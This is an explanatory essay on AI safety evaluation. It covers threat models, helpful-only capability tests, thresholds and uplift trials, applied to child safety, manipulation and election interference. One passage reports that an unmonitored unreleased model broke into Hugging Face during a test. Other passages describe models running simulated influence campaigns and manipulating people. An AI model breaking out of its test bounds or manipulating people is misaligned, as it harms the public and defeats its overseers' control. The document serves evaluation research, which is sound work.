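# Adapting catastrophic-risk evaluation methods to child safety, persuasion and election disinformation

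## Two kinds of safety testing for AI models

Safety testing of an AI model means finding out what harm the model could do or help somebody do, and whether the protections around it work. People from two professional traditions do this work for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and for image generators. Catastrophic-risk evaluators test whether a model could help cause extreme harm, such as a biological attack or a major cyber attack. Trust and safety, the older tradition, began at online platforms, whose staff dealt every day with users who committed fraud, harassed other people, spread terrorist propaganda or sexually exploited children.

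The two kinds of testing developed largely separately. In *Why trust and safety discussions are key to AI safety*, written for the World Economic Forum about a 2024 industry conference, Callegari noted that AI teams working on datasets might not know the established protocols for handling illegal content. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025), a former trust and safety director, still found the two communities holding separate conversations. Some developers now do both kinds of testing on the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, covers biological weapons in one chapter and child safety and elections in another, with quite different methods in each.

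### From threat model to release

A catastrophic-risk evaluation starts from a threat model, a description of who might do what with the model's help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for its most severe risks, includes two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. In one, a person with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, gets significant help in making and using a known weapon. In the other, a well-funded team uses the model in place of a world-leading specialist to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

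Anthropic ran much of the capability testing on a "helpful-only" version of the model, a copy with the safeguards against harmful answers removed, because testers learn little about what a model knows if it refuses to discuss pathogens. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and the company considers any score above 0.80 notable. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. Specialists also worked through attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating among the biologists was 2, defined as saving an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading expert.

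The testers then put the protections back and check whether a determined user can still get the dangerous help. For biology, the main protection is a set of classifiers, programs that screen exchanges as they happen. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in Fable 5.2, the version that followed in November, the classifiers block most biology research tasks and an older, weaker model answers instead.

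The developer then uses both sets of results to compare the model with its thresholds, the levels of capability at which it has committed to act. People have to interpret the scores to make this comparison. Anthropic admitted that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes the lower biology threshold, and treated Mythos 5.1 as having passed it as a precaution. It judged that the model had not crossed the upper one, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with the same verdict on the November version but complained, it seems fairly, that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have changed it.

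The release decision comes last and need not be a plain yes or no. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards allow it to offer Fable to everyone, while organisations in biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the same underlying model with looser safeguards.

### The trust and safety cycle

Anthropic's scaling policy covers only catastrophic risks. The company addresses other harms through its research on societal impacts and its Usage Policy, a list of prohibited uses. Trust and safety work usually begins with written rules like these. Since June 2025 the field has had an international standard, ISO's *The safe framework* (2025), for organisations that manage content and conduct on their public-facing digital products. David Sullivan of the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an industry body, describes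 its commitments in AEI's *Building a global standard for trust and safety*. Under these commitments, rules should be carefully considered and clearly explained, and enforcement should be proportionate and effective.

Once a rule is in place, platforms look for violations. They run classifiers over what users post, compare uploads with shared databases of digital fingerprints of known illegal files, and spot-check random samples of live output. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online-safety regulator, ranks spot checks among the simplest and least rigorous methods. Staff then enforce the rule by removing the material, suspending the account or, for serious crimes, informing the authorities. topDNS, an internet-industry initiative, includes notice and redress for users among the practical measures under the standard, since moderators make mistakes.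 Users also report material that detection missed. Staff then revise the rules and detectors and repeat the process. TSPA's *SbD*, a guide from the field's professional association, calls this feedback loops with harm measurement.

This cycle has no single release decision. Good practice includes a risk assessment before launch, but most of the evidence comes from real use. Staff see what people actually do with a product, but only afterwards, and only if a detector flags it or somebody complains, which a frightened child may not do.

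AI developers have borrowed from this tradition for their pre-release tests. Anthropic draws its test questions from its Usage Policy, with harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. It also includes harmless requests on the same sensitive subjects to catch a model that refuses too much.

### What each test can answer

A capability evaluation measures what testers can get a model to do. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, places this evaluation before safeguards are added and allows testers every available aid, including further training, because they are looking for the upper limit. A safeguard test measures how much of that capability a user can still get once refusals, filters and monitoring are in place. Testers have to repeat the safeguard test whenever the model or its protections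 change.

The results of a safeguard test depend heavily on the setting. In Anthropic's simulated conversations on child safety, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately from start to finish in 84% of those run on the bare programming interface that outside developers use, and in 100% of those run on the company's consumer website, where standing instructions apply. Neither figure reflects the effect of the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds in production.

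Capability evaluations and safeguard tests have different purposes, but both can use benchmarks or red teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, run in the same way on many models so that testers can compare a model with others or with its own predecessor. Ofcom describes an early example from 2024 by ML Commons, an industry and research group, with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm, including child sexual exploitation. Fixed sets of prompts become outdated where offenders and vulnerable users keep changing their vocabulary.

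Red teaming is adversarial. A 2023 US executive order, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Red teamers look for ways somebody could make the system fail, including ways that no list foresaw. According to Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), they imitate real attacks on a whole product, whereas a benchmark usually scores the model alone. In Ofcom's outline, they set an objective, write and enter attacks, analyse the outputs and act on the findings. They can also pursue any weakness that an early attempt finds. However, two exercises are hard to compare, and a clean result may mean only that the wrong people did the attacking. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises current practice for its narrow focus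 on technical vulnerabilities.

All of these produce answers that have to be graded. An automated grader, which is a model or classifier that scores another model's output, decides whether each answer is harmful. Graders make it possible to test tens of thousands of prompts, but their errors carry over into the results. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly, and its tests on illegal drugs flagged many answers for containing procedural detail even though they actively discouraged drug use.

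### Three harms

Child sexual exploitation takes several forms that look very different to a tester. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) consists of images and video, now including AI-generated imagery where the law covers it. Callegari cites a count by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, of 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web abuse site within a month. In grooming, an adult gradually wins a child's trust in order to abuse them, and much of this happens in ordinary words. In sexual extortion, the offender threatens to publish real or fabricated sexual images of the victim unless the victim sends money or more images. A model also has to handle two kinds of user. *CAREBench* (2026), a text-only benchmark for child-safety risks, notes that the person typing may be a child in danger or an adult who wants help harming one.

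Manipulative persuasion changes what people believe or do by bypassing their judgement, for example through deception or by exploiting their trust. According to Anthropic, the signs of a highly capable manipulator include building relationships on its own initiative and shifting a person's beliefs over a long period without the person noticing. The boundary between manipulation and other persuasion is hard to draw because advertisers and campaigners also appeal to people's feelings, as does a doctor who frightens a patient into giving up smoking.

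Election interference ranges from false messages about where to vote to influence operations, which are coordinated, deceptive campaigns to shift public opinion or an election result, often through networks of fake accounts. It only partly overlaps with manipulation, because a voter who goes to the wrong polling station loses her vote without changing her mind. Much of the work in an influence operation looks innocent when each task is viewed separately. Anthropic's newer test conversations on influence operations include requests to debug code, classify posts or edit copy, and the simulated user reveals the deceptive purpose only gradually.

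### How these harms differ from a weapon

A biological attack would be rare, but a single success would be a disaster, so testers look for any way past the safeguards. Child exploitation and election deception are frequent, so the harm depends on the failure rate multiplied by the number of attempts. Even an excellent test score can leave that total uncertain. On single harmful requests about child safety, sent through the bare interface, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 99.90% of the time, with a margin of error of 0.15 percentage points. The true failure rate could therefore be anywhere from close to zero to about one in 400. Over a million such requests, that range runs from almost no harmful answers to about 2,500.

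The catastrophic harm is also still hypothetical, while the others have already happened and left a record. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that AI risks are turning from technical possibilities into recurring harms, though it warns that reporting biases affect the totals. Even a poor record lets testers check their predictions, which nobody can do for an AI-assisted pandemic. But a record can also make developers less likely to choose a harm for testing. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls for a harm to be "net new", meaning impossible at that scale or cost with older tools.

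Then there is the matter of adding up. A weapon causes its damage in one event; exploitation and manipulation cause theirs across very many people. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes expected harm as the common measure for thresholds on misuse, with cyber attacks and biological weapons as its examples. In its simplest form, expected harm is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over all outcomes:

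E(H) = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

Suppose an attack has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would kill a million people. Its expected toll is 100 deaths a year, the same as that of 100 separate killings. Testers cannot treat the two alike, because the killings can be counted, while the estimate for the attack depends on a tiny probability that nobody can observe. Total harm is even harder to calculate for manipulation, because there is no agreed unit for adding up a thousand slightly altered opinions.

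The law also treats testing for these harms differently. A biologist can lawfully ask a model about virology under controlled conditions. Ofcom pointed out in 2024 that making or possessing CSAM was a criminal offence in the UK, so a company that tested directly for it risked prosecution. Parliament has since created a way to protect authorised testers. Persuasion experiments are generally lawful, but they need consenting participants, and experimenters should not try to sway a real election.

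Finally, some of these harms are disputed. People agree that pandemics and child abuse are harmful, but they disagree about whether a one-sided political message is manipulation or ordinary campaigning. A grader cannot score such a message until someone writes a rule that settles the question, so choosing who writes the rule is part of designing the test.

### The question of transfer

Which parts of catastrophic-risk evaluation, then, still work when the harm is child sexual exploitation, manipulation or election interference?

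One position is that the methods already exist and only need to be used consistently. Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* advises evaluators, "regardless of risk domain", to bring in subject experts, test the whole system as well as the model, vary the wording of prompts, and consider marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what existing tools already make possible. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) groups biological weapons, large-scale disinformation and CSAM in a single category of intentional misuse for outside auditors to examine. On this view, child safety has received too little attention and should be tested as rigorously as catastrophic risks.

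The other position is that some harms need new methods. *CAREBench* argues this for child safety, because attention has gone mostly to imagery while many failures begin without anything explicitly prohibited. *Reality Check* (2025) calls for a new evaluation ecosystem to capture real-world effects, with field testing alongside red teaming to find out whether a weakness shows up in regular use. Vykhrest considers red teaming by technical experts valuable but insufficient, because it leaves out some languages and misses risks that are obvious to people who have lived with them.

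Anthropic has already applied the pattern of its weapons tests, with a helpful-only model and tiers of capability, to one of these areas, influence operations. The model ran two simulated social-media campaigns, one to depress voter turnout and one to inflame social divisions, and scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32. Those scores were within the range of the upper tier for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The scores were close to the test's maximum, and the campaigns targeted other copies of Claude playing the public. The threat model and tiers transferred well enough, but the measurement did not, because the upper tier depends partly on whether real people come to trust the model and keep their altered beliefs. Running the same simulation more consistently would not have shown whether they do.

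## Choosing which harms to test and setting thresholds

Anthropic could put its influence-campaign scores in a tier because its staff had defined each tier in advance. Many developers of large models now set such definitions out in published safety policies. The research organisation METR compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine.

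### If-then commitments

A threshold commits a developer to having a particular safeguard in place before release if a model has a particular capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, sets two such thresholds for biological and chemical capability, which resemble Anthropic's two threat models. At the "High" level, a model could help a novice with a known weapon, and OpenAI will not deploy the model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, a model could help an expert develop a new weapon, and OpenAI requires safeguards even during development.

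To set a threshold, a developer starts with a disaster and works out the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn developers if a model might reach the real threshold before the next full assessment. Thresholds let a developer postpone costly safeguards until a model needs them. They also commit the developer to those safeguards before anyone knows how profitable the model will be.

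OpenAI had to act on one of these if-then promises in August 2026, when early evidence suggested that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the Critical level for cyber attacks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training, a hold on its largest planned training run, and monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Another unreleased model had meanwhile broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring that model because the company had underestimated what it could do. If-then promises give no protection when the developer misjudges whether a model meets the condition for acting.

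The promise also requires a capability that models do not yet have, a link from that capability to severe harm, and a measurable trigger. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, agree to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. For OpenAI to track a capability, the harm from it must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example baseline for "net new".

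### Do the three harms fit?

Abusive imagery doesn't meet the requirement that models lack the capability being tested. Image generators have been able to produce realistic people for years, and offenders already use them to make sexual images of children. Grooming and extortion hardly need a special capability, since any fluent chatbot can write a message that flatters a lonely teenager. Models can also write convincing false posts about an election. They may still be unable to run a whole campaign against a real public without help, but Anthropic's near-maximum scores in simulation suggest that models would soon reach a threshold set at that level.

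Extreme persuasion suits a threshold much better. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes the threshold OpenAI once used for its Critical level: content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. This is far beyond writing a good advertisement, so a threshold could still give useful warning.

Whether a harm counts as severe depends on whether victims can be added up across cases. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. No single case of child exploitation comes near this, but the definition does not require the harm to come from a single event. Two of the other criteria arguably favour including abusive imagery. Offenders could not have made it so cheaply and in such volume with the tools of 2021, and victims cannot withdraw an image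 once it circulates. The case for excluding it is therefore less obvious than it looks, and may depend on whether sexual abuse and its psychological effects count as grave injury. Election disinformation is harder to include because, although a stolen election could lead to violence, it would do so through a long chain of decisions by other people.

All three harms are difficult to measure. A model reaches DeepMind's threshold for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts. Somebody has to decide how large a change is substantial, and DeepMind has begun to explore this in experiments with people. The law restricts testing for abusive imagery. In elections, analysts can count fake accounts and posts but can rarely separate their effect from that of everything else voters saw and heard.

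### When the capability is already public

A capability trigger is meant to identify which models need stronger safeguards, but it cannot do this for abusive imagery. Some open-weight image models can already produce such material, and anyone can download these models, run them privately and alter them. A new image generator will often be able to produce it too, so a developer who tests only for that capability learns almost nothing about how much harm the release would cause.

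A more useful calculation starts from the attempts people make:

expected harm = attempts × share that succeed × average harm of each success

A developer could base a trigger on each of these terms. The number of attempts depends largely on how many people use the product and who they are. The share that succeed is the failure rate of the safeguards. The average harm depends partly on how quickly the developer responds, because detecting a failure within minutes and closing the account may prevent further offences. To illustrate with invented numbers, a developer might commit to switching a feature off if more than one in 100,000 relevant requests gets a harmful answer, and to keeping it off until the fault is repaired. It might also commit to having outside specialists test the product before it passes ten million users.

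Catastrophic-risk frameworks already contain most of what developers would need to set thresholds for child safety. When DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk from a dangerous model is acceptable, it may consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, and how often people have attempted similar misuse. OpenAI sets a minimum level of effectiveness for each safeguard. Developers could apply these criteria to child safety with fairly little change, although the capability threshold that normally triggers them would be of no use.

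Open-weight release is the exception because a developer that publishes a model's parameters cannot monitor how people use them. DeepMind points out that anyone who has the parameters may be able to remove the safeguards, so a low failure rate on the developer's own website is weak evidence of how the copies will behave. The developer has to return to a capability evaluation before release, because it cannot recall the files afterwards.

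### One disaster and two million small harms

Many AI thresholds are based more on severity than on expected harm, and some are based on the severity of a single incident. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the harm must arise from a single incident.

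An example with invented figures shows the effect of that rule. Suppose that releasing a model adds a one in 1,000 chance each year of a biological attack that would kill or seriously injure 50,000 people. Suppose also that people ask the same model for manipulative messages 800 million times a year, and that its safeguards fail once in every 400 requests, so it produces two million such messages. Most do little damage, but one in 1,000 leads to a serious injury, for instance by persuading a patient to abandon treatment.

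| Invented figures, per year | Biological attack | Manipulative messages |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of events | 0.001 | 2,000,000 |
| People killed or seriously injured per event | 50,000 | 0.001 on average |
| Expected number of people killed or seriously injured | 50 | 2,000 |
| Most people harmed in any one event | 50,000 | 1 |
| Above a line of 50 people per incident? | Yes | No |

The messages do 40 times as much expected harm, yet only the attack counts as catastrophic. If the developer improved its safeguards so that they failed once in 4,000 requests, this would spare 1,800 people a year, but no rule with a per-incident threshold would require it. The classification also depends on what counts as an incident. If one flaw in a filter let all two million messages through, a lawyer could perhaps argue that this was a single incident with 2,000 victims.

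The result is less certain than it looks in the table. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends using broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, to estimate the chance of rare events with little or no history. If the true chance of the attack is between one in 10,000 and one in 100, the expected toll is between 5 and 500 people. The link between messages and injuries is uncertain too. If between one in 10,000 and one in 100 messages causes an injury, the toll is between 200 and 20,000. The two ranges overlap, so the ranking could be reversed. Expected harm also leaves out whether the casualties happen all at once, which many people care about. Fifty thousand casualties at once could overwhelm hospitals and start a wider crisis, while the same number spread over 25 years would not.

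### Where current policies draw the line

Google DeepMind added a manipulation level to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), described the level as a response to models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour on a scale that causes severe harm. The current version, 3.1 of April 2026, labels the level "exploratory" and allows for substantial changes because research on manipulation as a severe risk is still young. DeepMind also argues against very costly measures to prevent theft of such a model, since the harm would come slowly and society has defences of its own.

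The April update added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. These could have suited everyday manipulation, but so far DeepMind has defined them only for weapons and for risks from AI research and misaligned models. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the lower levels but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

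In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks, saying that the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, along with limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split over the revised framework as a whole. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk, so dropping persuasion also removed a possible reason to stop a release.

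Mowshowitz accepts that society has to respond to persuasive AI but does not think this excuses OpenAI from tracking the extreme case. His objection seems right, because even with a rule about how a model should behave, OpenAI still needs to find out what the model could do if somebody removed the rule. His review *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* lists honesty and support for human agency among the five values at the centre of the Model Spec's latest version. Those values may well reduce manipulation in ordinary use, but they do not commit OpenAI to new safeguards at any particular level of persuasive ability. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but its stated plans concern monitoring, alignment and security and do not mention persuasion or child safety.

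European regulators take manipulation more seriously, at least on paper. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code of practice requires providers always to assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. Child sexual exploitation is not one of the four named risks, so it would have to fall under that wider duty. The code allows the triggers that child safety needs, because providers may define a tier using estimates of risk or a model's propensities in addition to its capabilities. Signatories of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also accept that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art measures. It is hard to say what those measures are for manipulation while a leading developer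 still calls its own manipulation threshold exploratory.

California's law is narrower. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists models that help with weapons of mass destruction, commit cyber attacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape their developer's control. An adult who uses a chatbot to extort a child falls outside this definition, both because a person directs the crime and because there is only one victim. A campaign of false messages about polling places would usually fall outside it too, because it injures nobody and destroys no property.

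Child safety is almost absent from the companies' frameworks too. In METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve companies, only Cohere listed child sexual exploitation, and its policy is one of the three without capability thresholds. Only DeepMind and NVIDIA listed manipulation. Some companies address child safety elsewhere. Anthropic tests for it under its Usage Policy, and OpenAI (2026) gives youth safety its own heading in its public policy agenda, next to the one for frontier models. But the promise to withhold a model until its safeguards are good enough is part of the catastrophic-risk frameworks, which mostly leave out child safety.

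### Marginal risk

Much of the reasoning behind these choices comes from a debate about open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that critics should judge such a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond search engines, editing software and other models, and by how well existing defences would cope, rather than by everything a criminal could do with it. For several kinds of misuse, they found too little research to make that judgement. Their approach was a useful correction at a time when a chatbot could look dangerous for repeating information available in library books. SB 53 takes a similar approach by excluding risks from publicly accessible information from its definition of catastrophic risk.

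How much risk an image generator adds depends on the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open image models added a considerable risk of non-consensual sexual images of adults. Generators have plainly also made abusive images of children easier to produce than they were with the editing software of 2021. Compared with the open-weight models already in circulation, one more generator may add very little for a determined offender, but it could still add a good deal for other people. For example, a teenager who would never install a specialist model might misuse an app already on his phone.

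People produced disinformation in bulk long before chatbots, and an influence operation still has to reach an audience and win its trust. If those tasks are harder than writing the posts, making the posts easier to write adds only a little. This argument is weaker for a model that can also run the accounts, answer replies and adjust the message, because it takes over some of the work that used to limit the operation.

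DeepMind and OpenAI use more than one baseline. DeepMind measures uplift in its misuse thresholds relative to a world without generative AI, and OpenAI measures help with biological weapons relative to the tools available in 2021. Both companies take other developers' models into account later, when they decide how strong the safeguards must be. DeepMind reasons that its release probably adds little risk if an equally capable public model has few protections. OpenAI may relax its requirements in such a case, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it announces the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

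The objection to marginal risk is that it lets developers excuse a harm because it is already common. Every developer can point to the others, and each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten companies each release a model that increases the harm by 5%. Each can call its contribution small, but together they increase the harm by 63%. OpenAI's conditions and a baseline fixed in 2021 both guard against some of this. DeepMind's framework also partly answers the objection by treating frequent attempts at misuse as a reason for stronger safeguards. For abusive imagery, that consideration conflicts with the marginal-risk argument, and the framework has no rule for which should take precedence. Marginal risk seems a reasonable way to decide where scarce testers should look first, but it is a poor reason to leave a known fault unrepaired,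 since a company can reduce the harm done with its own product whatever its competitors do.

### How wide should a framework be?

OpenAI says its high bar ensures that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. This argument has merit, because frequent harms produce complaints, headlines and lawsuits every week, and a committee handling all of them might have little time for the risk of a future pandemic. A threshold that every model passes also soon becomes a formality. Including political persuasion would add disputes about which messages are acceptable, which the people who judge biological risk are not especially qualified to resolve.

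But a framework's narrow scope also affects which teams get money, senior staff and the power to delay a launch. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that the planning stage of risk management determines which impacts are emphasized and how much risk is acceptable. If child exploitation is left out at that stage, a bad test result may go to a product team with a launch date to meet. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, but its definition of that risk gives them no reason to publish the failure rate they tolerate when users ask for help grooming a child.

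These harms probably need two different triggers, but the same committee could have authority over both. Extreme persuasion belongs in a catastrophic-risk framework because models could still develop that capability and it could do damage on a very large scale. Child exploitation and everyday election deception do not fit a capability trigger, and widening the definition of catastrophe to include them would make it less useful for assessing pandemic risks. A developer could instead set limits on failure rates for these harms, measure those rates before release and again in live use, and let the committee that can stop a launch over a biology result also stop one over a child-safety result.

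## Trials that measure how much AI helps a wrongdoer

The argument over marginal risk is about what researchers call uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the tools they already have. Researchers try to estimate uplift with randomised controlled trials, a method borrowed from medicine, in which one group gets the model and another goes without. The Frontier Model Forum classes these trials separately from benchmarks and red teaming, which test the model, because a trial tests the people who use it.

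### How an uplift trial works

Researchers first decide whose abilities they want to measure, then recruit people within that range of skill. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, wanted people with a little scientific training for a trial on planning attacks with weapons of mass destruction. In biology, they accepted people who had passed at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology but had not finished a degree in the field.

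A computer then assigns each person at random to one of two groups, called arms. One arm gets the model and the internet, and the other gets only the internet. Because assignment is random, the arms should be about equally able and hard-working, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the model.

All participants get the same task, such as a harmless laboratory procedure or a written plan, which stands in for the harm because nobody may carry out the real act. Experts score the work without knowing whether the participant had a chatbot, so that their opinion of AI cannot affect the marks. Participants do know whether they have one, and their expectations of it may change how they work.

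Uplift is the success rate in the model arm minus the success rate in the internet arm:

uplift = p₁ − p₀

A different set of volunteers would have produced a slightly different figure, so researchers report a range around it. With n₁ and n₀ people in the two arms, the 95% confidence interval is approximately:

uplift ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀]

Suppose each arm has 100 people, and 30 succeed with the model and 20 without it. The uplift is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 22. The model may have doubled the success rate or slightly lowered it. With 400 people in each arm and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 4 to 16, and the researchers could conclude that the model helped. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many people, which is a large part of why good trials are expensive.

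Not everybody uses "uplift" in this sense. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that OpenAI has used it to mean the improvement from one model version to the next, a comparison that involves no human participants.

### A laboratory trial in biology

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the most thorough public trial of this kind in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The staff told them what to achieve but not how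 to do it.

The 77 people in the model arm could use the leading systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks, on cells, DNA and the virus. Four people in the model arm completed all three (5.2%), as did five in the internet arm (6.6%). The formula above gives an uplift of −1.4 points, with an interval from about −9 to 6, though the approximation is rough when so few people succeed. Hong and colleagues report a ratio of 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

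Other measures looked better for the models. In the cell task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with a model and 55.3% without, but the difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. People with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner, and they tended to get further through the other procedures even when they did not finish. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

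The models may have helped participants despite this null result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the much lower rate they found in the internet arm, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial does make a very large effect unlikely for these models and these beginners. At the top of the interval, models would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%. The trial is also good evidence against treating a benchmark score as an estimate of uplift, since leading models were already outperforming experts on written biology tests. Participants in both arms rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, and the models they tested are now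 well over a year old.

Some researchers doubt the value of seeking a single verdict. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that a good study should record what people do at each step, and gives observations of how they use the system the same weight as the numbers. Hong and colleagues' experience supports this, because without step-by-step records they would have had little to analyse except nine successes.

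*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run such trials and describes two further difficulties. One interviewee expected members of the control group to cheat by using AI, because a chatbot is much easier to get than an experimental drug. Developers may also change a model during a trial. Both problems occurred on a small scale in Hong and colleagues' trial, where four people in the internet arm admitted to occasional use of AI and two new models came out before the trial ended.

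### A proposal for misuse in general

Researchers have also used this design outside biology. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges. Gupta and colleagues' trial had 527 participants and covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want developers to routinely measure "harmful capability uplift" for every serious kind of misuse. They argue that red teamers usually stop once a model has produced something harmful, so they don't learn whether a user could act on the answer or could have found it just as easily elsewhere.

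Gupta and colleagues' results support that argument. Experts judged that the model gave some participants expert-level instruction in all four weapons domains, from 19% of cases in biology to 69% in chemistry. But access to the model made a material difference only to the radiological plans. A developer who looked only at the quality of the instructions would have flagged a risk in every domain. Amazon, where the trial took place, then changed the model's training and filters, and the results of a repeat test no longer exceeded the thresholds. Nobody carried out the plans, so "success" here means an expert's estimate that a plan would work.

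Vaccaro and colleagues recommend three conditions: people with ordinary tools, people with the model, and the model alone. If the model does as well alone as with a person, the person is adding little, and a criminal might be able to automate the task. They express uplift as a ratio instead of a difference:

U = success with the model ÷ success without it

In the invented example above, U is 1.5. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people a new capability. In a small trial, this warning could easily be false. If 5% of people can do a task unaided, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 unaided volunteers will succeed.

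The proposal also departs from some usual practices in behavioural science. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Researchers who find no significant effect should also have to show that any effect lies within limits they set in advance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is stricter about positive findings and asks for a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims. That threshold seems right for drawing a scientific conclusion but too strict for deciding whether to add a safeguard.

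The proposal is harder to apply to frequent harms. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect worth detecting, which may be sensible for a weapon, but much smaller effects matter for fraud. Suppose criminals make a million attempts a year and 1% succeed. A model that raised the success rate to 1.2% would create 2,000 more victims, although U would be only 1.2. A trial would need about 70,000 attempts in each arm to have a 95% chance of detecting that change. The trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants.

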